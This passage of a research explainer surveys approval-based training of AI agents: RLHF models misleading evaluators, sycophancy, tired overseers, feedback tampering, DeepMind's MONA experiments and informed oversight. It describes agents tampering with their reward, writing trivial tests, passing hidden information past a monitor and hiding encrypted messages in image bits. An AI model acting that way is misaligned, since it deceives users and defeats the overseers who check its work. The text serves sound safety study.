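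Byrnes thinks the brain does this through an innate drive he calls "Approval Reward". When Alex thinks of himself as honest, he immediately feels good, without waiting for anyone's praise. Byrnes doesn't claim that this always keeps Alex honest, since other motives can outweigh it. The feeling also depends on what Alex believes his idol values, and he may be wrong about that. An AI that imagined its overseer's reaction would likewise depend on how well it imagined the overseer.

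The computer engineer Wei Dai asked what would correct the imagined approval if it stopped matching what is good. He also doubted that people are good evidence that the arrangement works for difficult tasks. He couldn't think of anyone in philosophy or long-term strategy who was motivated mainly by the imagined approval of fictional or historical figures. People in those fields seemed to him to want approval from other living people. He suggested that if some people do make the world better, this may be partly because their intelligence is limited. Designers can't rely on such a limit in an AI, because somebody else can copy the design and remove it.

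Byrnes answered that even a few people who sometimes act on a self-image give researchers something to learn from. He compared this to the Wright brothers, who learned a lot from soaring birds but did not build a plane that looked like one. He did not claim to have answered the question about grounding, and he wrote that he had "no such plan" for aligning advanced AI. Another commenter suggested instead that Alex avoids tricking Hugh because Hugh would turn against him if he found out. Pride and caution would produce the same behavior in most cases, but a merely cautious AI would stop being honest once it was sure it could get away with deception.

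### Can people tell when an answer is wrong?

Even an agent that never plans to change Hugh can mislead him if training rewards it for outputs that only look good. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers collect people's judgments of a model's outputs, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments, and then train the first model to get high predicted scores.

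One task was to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. 35 evaluators each had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and ten students each had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. The training reward for programming was a stand-in for human judgment and depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests available. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

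After training, evaluators approved of more outputs, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setup, but hardly any more of the outputs were correct. The evaluators also accepted a much larger share of the wrong ones:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
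| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained models' outputs. In programming, they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and its wrong programs often passed them all.

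Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs in the training setup may explain much of this result. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens during training, so the model usually lacked the information needed to answer correctly. The reward model didn't see the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer model that could read the full passages, and accuracy rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they corrected only this setup.

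Wen's side replied that such cuts are common in practice and that they had left the passage out deliberately, because people with little time can't check long sources either. But the original paper did not mention these choices and presented its setup as standard. The experiment still shows what can happen when training rewards persuasiveness because neither the agent nor its judge has the facts. It is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect on models that can find the right answer.

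More recent experiments have tested how well people check an AI's work. In a study described in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes contained a silent defect. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They made generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it. An agent trained on Hugh's approval has a strong incentive to fail silently, even though visible failures are safer for him.

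People may not notice when somebody changes their judgment. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed them the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had chosen. They didn't notice the switch in 91% of these trials, and some gave detailed reasons for preferring the response they had rejected. So a designer who checks Hugh's ratings by asking him to justify them can't learn much from a fluent justification.

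Wu then trained reward models on data with some of the preferences reversed. Reversing between a sixth and a third of them, depending on the model, halved the strength of the reward signal but hardly changed the accuracy figure developers usually check. When half were reversed, choosing the response with the highest predicted reward was no better than choosing at random, yet the predicted reward kept rising as the number of responses to choose from increased. If Arthur used such a predictor, he would appear to be improving even though his choices were getting no better.

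### Flattery

Sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, is a simple way to win approval. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal behavior. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Participants still trusted and preferred the sycophantic models, so their approval was a poor sign that the AI had helped them.

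But raters don't reward agreement everywhere. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared the responses that people preferred with those they rejected in three large datasets. The share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in votes from users of the website Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

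When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to how developers choose and instruct raters. A voter on an open website may pick the answer he likes, while someone asked to rate answers on values may think harder about whether the user deserves agreement. A designer can therefore reduce the bias by changing who Hugh is and what he judges.

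Even a small bias can have a large effect on an agent that always takes the top-rated action. Suppose Hugh would rate an honest reply 0.80 and a slightly flattering version 0.81. Arthur then sends the flattering version every time, although Hugh barely prefers it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measures this kind of bias in publicly available reward models. For each prompt containing a mistaken view, researchers generated 64 responses that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses got the higher average reward. Training on those rewards would teach a model to agree with the user's mistake.

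Hugh may tire of flattery if Arthur overdoes it. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people tend to see an AI positively when they find it excited about their ideas, but not when they find it obsequious. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 participants to make economic and social decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, but its advice still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Of the experts surveyed beforehand, 82% had expected it to drive them apart.

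When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, this effect became weaker, but its users still ended up no further apart than people who had used no chatbot. Users also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann favor the explanation that users expect some flattery and allow for it, while still learning from the information in the advice. This is reassuring if Hugh knows Arthur's habits, but less so if Arthur searches for new ways to please him, because Hugh can't allow for a kind of persuasion he hasn't met before.

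### Tired overseers

Fatigue can make Hugh's ratings worse even without a search for persuasive actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this could feed back into training. People who supervise AI agents have to approve one request after another, and after a while many stop paying close attention. A tired overseer might approve a plan because the explanation reads well, even though an alert overseer might have studied the plan and rejected it. If developers treat the approval as a sign of success, training favors confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Such plans make it still harder for the next overseer to stay alert.

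No one in this loop has to intend the result, and the agent doesn't have to plan ahead. By Demski's argument, an agent has no reason to plan to wear Hugh down, but training can still select for outputs that wear him down. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through behavior its designer would not want. Here, the model can do this by exploiting the human rater's weaknesses.

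The feedback loop is a hypothesis, since Mitchell and colleagues combine earlier findings about automation and attention but don't measure the loop. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a similar effect and a way to test for it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. Collecting more ratings would average out mistakes that differ from rater to rater, but it wouldn't remove a shared shift, and a predictor of Hugh's ratings would learn that shift as if it were his real opinion.

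Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers take breaks, rotate between tasks, and write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to check whether the overseer still catches them. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with the output of an AI system that judges teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's output contained a planted error and 17% where it was correct, so they often kept their rating even when they noticed a mistake.

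## What happened when approval-based training was tested?

Researchers were training agents on people's immediate ratings five years before Christiano proposed doing so for safety. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) described TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, for example by pressing a button. The agent uses these signals to learn a model, Ĥ(s, a), of how the person would rate action a in situation s. It then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. This is nearly Arthur's rule, with Ĥ in place of E[R(a)].

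A TAMER agent doesn't add up future ratings. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects, so her rating is a direct label for that action. The agent therefore doesn't have to work out which earlier actions earned a late reward. Its predictions don't have to be exact either, because the agent makes the choices the trainer wants as long as Ĥ ranks the actions as she would.

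Knox and Stone wanted to let people who couldn't program teach agents quickly. In two test tasks, their agents learned a good policy in fewer attempts than agents without a trainer. Knox and Stone weren't studying agents that interfere with their own ratings.

### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind studied such agents in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), which built on Christiano's posts. They used a simulated 3D world in which the distance between two blocks represented the agent's latest score, and the agent could change this feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks. The agent's task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then unlock a door and take a large apple worth 10.

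Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy at every step. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other, and training uses only that rating. Suppose Hugh would rate working at 0.7 and tampering at 0.2, and that tampering adds 1 to the next rating. If Hugh rated the actions the agent took, working would get 0.7 and tampering 1.2, so training would favor tampering. If he instead rates the independently drawn action, and the agent tampers in a fraction p of steps, the average ratings are 0.7 + p for working and 0.2 + p for tampering. Working stays 0.5 ahead for any value of p. Christiano had used the same reasoning to explain why Arthur wouldn't choose an action just because it raised all his ratings.

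Uesato and colleagues proved that the method removes the incentive to tamper when tampering changes every rating by the same amount. The proof doesn't cover tampering that raises some ratings more than others. They compared two versions of decoupled approval with matching agents that received immediate approval for the actions they actually took:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
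|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Immediate approval, two versions | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, two versions | 6% and 12% | 13.7 and 11.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with feedback out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Switching to immediate approval reduced tampering the most. Agents trained this way disturbed the blocks when they came across them on the way to the apples, but didn't go looking for them. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. Even the agent with nothing to gain from the blocks disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so some of the tampering that was left was probably accidental.

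The overseer in this experiment did not try to penalize tampering. Uesato and colleagues also tried the more obvious remedy of training an ordinary agent with a penalty from a tampering detector. The agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered without the detector stopping it in 46% of episodes.

The results are averages of only two training runs. The overseer was also unrealistically good, because it was a network already trained on the true rewards. So the experiment tested whether an agent would corrupt good ratings before they reached it, not what happens when the ratings themselves are wrong.

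### What each agent has an incentive to control

Google DeepMind's MONA, published in 2025, also drops the future rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning adds to the present one, but it gives the agent an overseer's rating of each action. At step i, the agent is trained to maximize rᵢᴵ + rᵢᴬ, where rᵢᴵ is the immediate reward and rᵢᴬ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later.

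Farquhar and colleagues proved a theorem about which things each kind of agent could benefit from influencing. An agent has a "control incentive" over something if it could get a higher score by controlling that thing directly. Let sᵢ be the situation that results from action aᵢ. When an ordinary agent chooses aᵢ, it has a control incentive over sᵢ, rᵢ, and every later situation and reward. A MONA agent has a control incentive over only sᵢ, rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ.

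The proof uses a diagram with an arrow from each variable to whatever it affects. An agent has a control incentive over a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to something that counts toward its score. For an ordinary agent, one such path is aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → rᵢ₊₁. A MONA agent's action can still affect rᵢ₊₁, but rᵢ₊₁ doesn't count toward the training score for aᵢ, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a high reward for later.

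A MONA agent still has an incentive to control the overseer's approval, rᵢᴬ, so training can teach it to make its current action look better than it is.

### Weak tests and hidden information

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks designed to make multi-step reward hacking easy to see. Two of the tasks had two steps and used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In these, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning let the second step's reward influence the first step.

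In the coding task, the model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to solve it. Another language model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of those tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The task represents future work in which developers can't fully judge the results and rely on the AI to help define success. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

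The researchers trained ten agents with each method. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For one problem about sorting a list, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. These agents got high training scores but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agents got lower training scores but did better on the held-back tests, and the program they wrote for the sorting problem sorted the list.

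In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, a podcast interview with one of MONA's developers, Filan asked why the MONA agents didn't write trivial tests too, since a trivial test can still be correct. Lindner answered that MONA gave the agents no incentive to write them. He also thought the model scoring the tests probably favored thorough ones, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He considered this a reasonable imitation of a human overseer, who would find ten identical tests odd even without understanding their purpose.

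Lindner's team didn't test rewarding correctness alone. The ordinary agents cheated even with the same scorer, so cutting off the later reward clearly mattered. But it might not have been enough if the scorer had given trivial and thorough tests the same score.

In the loan task, the agent summarized an invented loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. A monitor penalized any hint of nationality in the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 without nationality and 1 with it.

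Suppose the agent can write either an honest summary or one with a hidden message that conveys nationality, and the monitor would miss the message. Both summaries get a penalty of 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the reward for the decision, so the honest summary is worth 0.4 and the one with the hidden message is worth 1. MONA scores only the summary, so both are worth 0 and training doesn't push the agent toward hiding anything.

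The results, from five runs with each method, fit this calculation. Both kinds of agent avoided almost all of the monitor's penalties. The ordinary agents made nearly perfect decisions, while the MONA agents scored about 0.4. The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application. Only the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, which showed that they were passing nationality to themselves in a form the monitor missed.

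Training with the monitor didn't cause the agents to hide nationality. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed the information secretly. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began.

MONA's tie of 0 against 0 also means that training doesn't push the agent away from a summary that contains a hint. If a hint appeared by accident, the second step would reward the agent for using it. Lindner told Filan that this might still happen with stronger training, but he thought it was less likely when an agent needed to pass on more than one fact.

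### How far ahead can the agent safely look?

Camera Dropbox, the third task, is a small grid based on a toy problem by Stuart Armstrong. An agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want it to push in one box, which a camera then detects, ending the episode. But the agent can block the camera with a box first, then push both boxes into the hole and score twice.

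The researchers first trained a model policy to push in only one box. They then set the overseer's forecast for each situation to the reward this policy would earn from there. Blocking the camera doesn't bring this policy any closer to its one point, so it doesn't raise the forecast, whether or not the overseer recognizes the trick.

The researchers also varied how many steps of future reward the agent considered in this task. With one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in a single box. As the number grew, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where this took few steps and eventually from nearly all of them. In a variant where blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent started to cheat only when it looked further ahead.

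Random errors in the forecast mattered less than Lindner expected. An agent with a noisy forecast had to look further ahead to do the task well, but there was still a range, such as five to fifteen steps, in which it succeeded without cheating. Random errors are relatively harmless because they rarely favor the same bad plan at every step. When Filan asked about more systematic errors, Lindner agreed that these could be worse. He left open whether real overseers have biases that happen to reward preparations for cheating.

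MONA's agents might have avoided the trick only because they never discovered it. To test this, the researchers started one set of agents with a policy that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as an agent needed to learn the task from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changed the agents' incentives, at least on a small grid with an excellent forecast.

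Looking further ahead doesn't always make an agent better at its task. In an example Lindner gave, one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts only the first reward takes the first path. If it counts two, the totals are −9 and 9, so it takes the second. If it counts all three, the totals are 91 and −91, so it takes the first again. Cheating doesn't always increase with foresight either, because a harmful plan may happen to begin with a step that looks good. Farquhar and colleagues could therefore prove only that MONA removes the incentive to plan multi-step reward hacking, not that it rules out such hacking.

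The MONA paper also reports a failed experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. The agents tried various ways of cooperating, but under both methods they ended up competing as usual, so there was no reward hacking for MONA to prevent.

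### Forecasts and outcomes

In another version of the loan task, the researchers changed where the approval came from. They gave the agent's summary to a separate, fixed copy of the model, which made the loan decision. The reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. The agent being trained never had to cooperate with its own future self, but it still learned to write summaries that led the fixed model to use nationality without any open mention of it.

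Hacking returned because the approval measured whether the summary led to a profitable decision, however it did so. In terms of the earlier calculation, the honest summary was again worth up to 0.4, and a summary with hidden information could be worth more. MONA's protection therefore depends on approval that comes from someone's understanding of why a step is useful. Farquhar and colleagues rank the ways of producing approval roughly from safest to least safe:

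| Source of approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task himself | He rejects good steps that he couldn't build on |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be to the agent | He approves a step for a mistaken reason |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | It foresees a high reward and doesn't reveal that cheating will produce it |
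| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation | The agent nudges him into completing a hack unknowingly |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | It can use any hack that works in the simulation |
| The overseer waits for the real result | Training is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main experiments used the second method, which Farquhar and colleagues expect will often be the right one. They tested only parts of the ranking, so it rests mostly on argument.

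Outcomes can influence approval even when the overseer only forecasts them. Filan raised with Lindner an argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer predicts that the finished book will sell well and approves the paragraph, without realizing that the book will sell because it is effective propaganda for AI. Filan concluded that there is danger when the overseer correctly predicts a good-looking result but misses the bad way it comes about, and not when he foresees both or can't foresee the result at all.

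Lindner thought this middle case was unlikely for a person thinking a plan through, though he agreed that it could arise with a prediction market. Filan's other example was an AI that hands a task to another optimizer, such as a company or a computer program. The overseer may know that the optimizer will meet its target but be unable to predict how. Lindner accepted that this was a key problem in choosing an approval signal and said his team had no general answer.

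The ban on observing consequences may not have to be absolute. In the discussion below Farquhar and colleagues' announcement, Rohin Shah, the senior researcher on the project, was asked how MONA would work for an agent that uses a computer. He wrote that he would probably let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, which seemed safe to him and should prevent many silly mistakes. For example, an overseer who approves a click on "Menu" when the agent should have clicked "Book" can see the result and correct the mistake at the next step.

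### What a small pilot can show

In March 2026, Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reported a first attempt to replace the near-perfect overseer in the grid task with a learned one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from April 2026, includes MONA among methods for dealing with deception by AI agents.

Heath started with the data that Google DeepMind had released. They show how differently the two methods ended up:

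| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with an exact forecast, released data | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer, new run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm what the original data contain, but they aren't a new replication. For the learned overseer, Heath trained one model to predict the probability that an action was part of intended behavior and another to predict the probability that it was part of a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second, so an action with a 60% chance of being intended and a 10% chance of being part of a hack would get 0.5.

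The agent trained with the best learned overseer was never observed hacking, but it failed at the task most of the time. Heath acknowledges that blocking the camera and then scoring twice takes more skill than pushing in one box, so an agent that can seldom do the simple task has little opportunity to hack. The learned overseer may have restrained the agent, or its signal may have been too weak to teach the agent much.

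The training runs were also very short. Heath's longest had 3,072 steps, about 0.3% of the roughly one million in the original experiment, and the best result came after 1,536 steps. Most settings had only one run. With longer training, the agents might have learned either the intended behavior or how to cheat. The pilot doesn't show which, nor does it show that a learned overseer is safe or that it must be less useful. It does provide working code for a longer test.

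Heath's overseer included a model trained to recognize hacking, whereas MONA is meant to work even if the overseer can't recognize it. To test MONA's main claim, a longer experiment would need to include an overseer without that training.

### Chatbots and step-by-step supervision

Lindner calls training a chatbot on human ratings (RLHF) "kind of MONA already". RLHF usually rewards each response separately, so the chatbot gets no credit for steering the conversation toward a later response that will score well. Like MONA, it therefore protects against multi-step hacks but not against a single response that only looks good, such as a flattering one.

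The difference matters more for agents that do long tasks. Developers could let an agent work for a day and then reward the finished product, but this would also reward any tampering that made the product look better. Lindner suggested letting the agent work for about an hour and then judging whether its approach was sensible. MONA can combine the overseer's opinion with an immediate reward from the task itself, such as whether a program runs.

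Process supervision gives an AI feedback on each step of its work. As people usually practice it today, it differs from MONA because training still maximizes the sum of the scores for all the steps. In the loan task, that sum favors the summary with hidden information. Some researchers once used the term "process supervision" for what is now called MONA.

The experiments with language models tested this difference. The agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning received feedback on both steps, as in process supervision, but still hacked the reward. Shah said in the same discussion that the work was mainly meant to test the effect of not passing rewards backwards in time. He also said the idea came from Christiano, either directly or through Uesato.

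### Single-step hacks and other sources of goals

MONA doesn't stop an agent from cheating within one step. In the coding task, agents sometimes wrote programs that recognized each test input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. This kind of cheating needs no preparation in the first step, so MONA doesn't remove the incentive for it. The researchers discouraged it by penalizing long programs, which worked because they knew what the cheating looked like.

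Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect and usually do less damage. In one step, the agent has fewer options and can't first lead the overseer into a situation that nobody understands. Their argument is plausible for a click or a short piece of code, but much less so for a step as large as a complete business plan. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the model couldn't do catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. Developers would have to know what the model can do to choose that length, and the safe length may shrink as models improve.

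The method also has no direct effect on goals that an agent acquires in some other way. The goal an agent learns may differ from the reward that trained it, or developers may have given it a character with its own aims. Such an agent could work out what would serve its goal and take one harmless-looking step that commits its future self to a harmful plan. MONA doesn't reward this behavior, but it doesn't train it away if the step gets as much approval as the alternatives.

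All three successful tests used situations researchers had built to produce reward hacking, and the two with language models lasted only two steps. Lindner said in an interview that his team had wanted more realistic demonstrations, but training language models over many steps was too difficult when the project began. He thought it had probably become much easier since. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring rather than MONA for the AI systems of that time, because they thought developers could still find and fix reward hacking before it caused catastrophic harm. They developed MONA for systems whose cheating people can no longer recognize, and accepted that it would also keep an agent from learning some good strategies its overseer can't understand.

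## How far does the overseer's understanding limit the agent?

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano conceded that an approval-directed agent's decisions are limited by its own ability or its overseer's, whichever is lower. The overseer doesn't limit a goal-directed agent in this way, because the agent can do something whose results the overseer would welcome even if he could never have foreseen them.

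Arthur's limit depends on how well Hugh can judge an action after long thought, not on whether Hugh could have come up with it himself. This is looser than the literal reading, under which Arthur could save Hugh time but never do anything beyond him.

### Judging is often easier than devising

The forum post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* retells a story about the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was given a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as the numbers to its right, and the puzzle asks for that house's number and for n. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solved every puzzle of this kind.

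Hardly anyone could have found that fraction, but anyone can check that house 204 on a street of 288 is a correct answer. The numbers from 1 to 203 and the numbers from 205 to 288 both add up to 20,706. If Arthur proposed this answer, Hugh could confidently approve it without knowing how to find it.

The benefit depends on how rarely Hugh misjudges ideas. Suppose one idea in a hundred for a new delivery route is good. If Hugh has time to think of five, he has about a 5% chance of finding a good one. Arthur can think of 500, of which about five will be good. But if Hugh mistakes one bad idea in a hundred for a good one, about five bad ideas will look just as good to him, and Arthur will choose a good one only about half the time. If Hugh makes this mistake only once in a thousand, Arthur's success rate rises to about 91%.

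Hugh can also spend much longer on a decision than Arthur does. If Arthur decides in ten seconds and Hugh would think for eight hours, Hugh takes 2,880 times as long. Arthur predicts most of Hugh's ratings, so Hugh seldom has to do this work. Christiano's rule of thumb was that an overseer who costs ten times as much as the agent should rate fewer than a tenth of its actions. Applied to time, that rule would have Hugh rate fewer than one decision in 2,880. One reader worried that an agent might not learn enough about what its overseer wants from so few ratings.

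Christiano also suggested that Hugh compare two actions instead of scoring each one. Suppose Hugh wants to know whether a cup of coffee would be good for Alice. He is more likely to be right if he asks himself which option is better than if he estimates how happy she will be in a year with and without the coffee, then subtracts. The errors in those two estimates would be far larger than any effect of the coffee. Two agents can then propose rival actions, with one agent's gain being the other's loss. If both play this game as well as possible, neither will propose anything that Hugh finds clearly worse than another action it could have thought of.

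### Good actions that Hugh turns down

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a blunder. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000. It won the game, and Go players came to admire the move.

An imitation learner would almost never have played it. Whether an approval-directed agent would have depends on Hugh. If he were a professional who rated moves at first sight, he would probably have rated this one low. With several days to explore the continuations, he might have recognized its merit, as other players later did. But those players already knew that AlphaGo had won, whereas in the strictest version of approval-direction Hugh must rate the move before he knows the result. AlphaGo's judgment also came partly from millions of games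 against itself, and it could not put what it had learned into words.

Byrnes gives an example in which a few days of thought would not help at all. An AI that is supposed to invent futuristic nanotechnology considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up to stand for a concept that no living person has. A learned imitation of today's supervisor can't evaluate the plan, because today's supervisor doesn't know what the words mean.

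One commenter replied that the AI didn't start with the concept either. The supervisor should reject the plan if the concept is nonsense. Otherwise, the AI must have built it out of other concepts, which are probably easier for a person to understand. The commenter suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that a simulated supervisor understands well enough to repeat the experiments. This could work if the new concept is only a few steps from familiar physics, but if it is hundreds of steps away, Hugh would have to learn a new science before he could rate one action.

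Christiano described the same choice in the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that people can't understand. They can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or reject it because they don't understand it. Rejecting such designs every time means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

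People might accept that loss if everyone else accepted it too. In the interview, Christiano said that competitive pressure was in some sense the only reason there was a problem, because anyone who moves slowly and carefully falls behind others who don't. He then qualified this, guessing that without competition the problem might be about a third as large, since most people would still want to get richer quickly.

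One reader thought an AI might be good enough if it reasoned about right and wrong only as well as Christiano did. Christiano answered that moral reasoning wasn't the hard part, because an overseer also has to work out whether people really understand and control their situation. He thought it unwise to use powerful optimization to produce outcomes that merely look great to someone reasoning at his level. He agreed that human-level reasoning would be fine if nobody else were building AI systems that reasoned better.

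Wei Dai wondered whether the same limit affects people. He suggested that it might explain why some of the most gifted, such as John von Neumann and Terence Tao, went into mathematics, where others can check their work, rather than philosophy or long-term strategy. If so, the human example doesn't prove that the problem can be solved. Byrnes agreed that this might be part of the explanation, but thought that such people also enjoy thinking about mathematics.

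### Bad actions that Hugh can't fault

More dangerously, Hugh may also approve a harmful action because his limits keep him from seeing anything wrong with it. This can happen even if Arthur doesn't intend to deceive him, and even if Hugh is the more intelligent of the two.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, gives the example of an AI trained to write original novels. The AI is less intelligent than the person who judges its work. It copies an existing novel, changing the wording enough that a text search won't find the source. The judge would recognize the copying if he had both books in front of him, but only the AI knows which book it copied.

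Informed oversight is the problem of giving an overseer enough access to an agent's knowledge to judge the agent's actions correctly. Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicat, 2016) stated the condition precisely in *Informed oversight*. Let U(y) be the true value of an output y, and B(y) the overseer's score for it. Training the agent to maximize B(y) has the intended effect if B(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to the agent, which means roughly that the agent can't predict whether the score will be too high or too low. Christiano described a similar standard. If Arthur, the agent, expects two outcomes to get the same rating, he should be unable to tell which one Hugh, the overseer, would really prefer.

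In the novel example, Hugh might rate both an original story and a disguised copy 0.9. Arthur knows that Hugh would rate the copy 0.1 if he knew about the source, so Arthur can predict Hugh's error. Copying is also easier than writing an original story, so training is likely to favor it.

In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano suggested that Hugh could judge Arthur's choice by thinking for at least as long as Arthur, with at least as much evidence. *Informed oversight* includes an example in which this isn't enough. Suppose a Sudoku puzzle has many solutions. Arthur finds one and hands over only part of it. Hugh has the same puzzle, is better at Sudoku and spends longer on it. But most of the solutions he finds don't match Arthur's part, so he can't easily tell whether Arthur's numbers belong to a complete solution. Arthur knows they do because he has worked out the rest.

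Cryptography provides a starker example. Arthur has to draw pictures of cats, and Hugh wants to be sure they contain no hidden messages to an outsider. Arthur can encrypt a message with the outsider's public key and store it in the least significant bits of the picture, which ought to be random. Without the matching private key, Hugh can't distinguish the encrypted message from random bits, however clever he is. He has to score pictures with and without messages the same, so he can't train Arthur to leave the messages out.

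### Getting the agent to explain itself

One remedy is to let Hugh see how Arthur reached his decision. If Arthur looks things up in an external memory, Hugh can check which books he consulted. But if training has stored a novel's text in the connection strengths of Arthur's network, Hugh has no list of books to check, and Christiano thought this case would require new techniques.

Hugh would need to know the facts that Arthur is using, but he wouldn't have to understand everything that happens inside Arthur. Christiano gave the example of linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. He thought that a fitted model probably doesn't contain any knowledge its user lacks, even though fitting it is much easier than designing it by hand.

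Christiano also suggested training Arthur to produce a report along with each action. A report on a novel could list the works the novel borrows from. Taylor and colleagues point out that nobody knows what kind of report would be general enough. A list of works exposes copying, but not a hidden message or a kind of fault the designers had never thought of.

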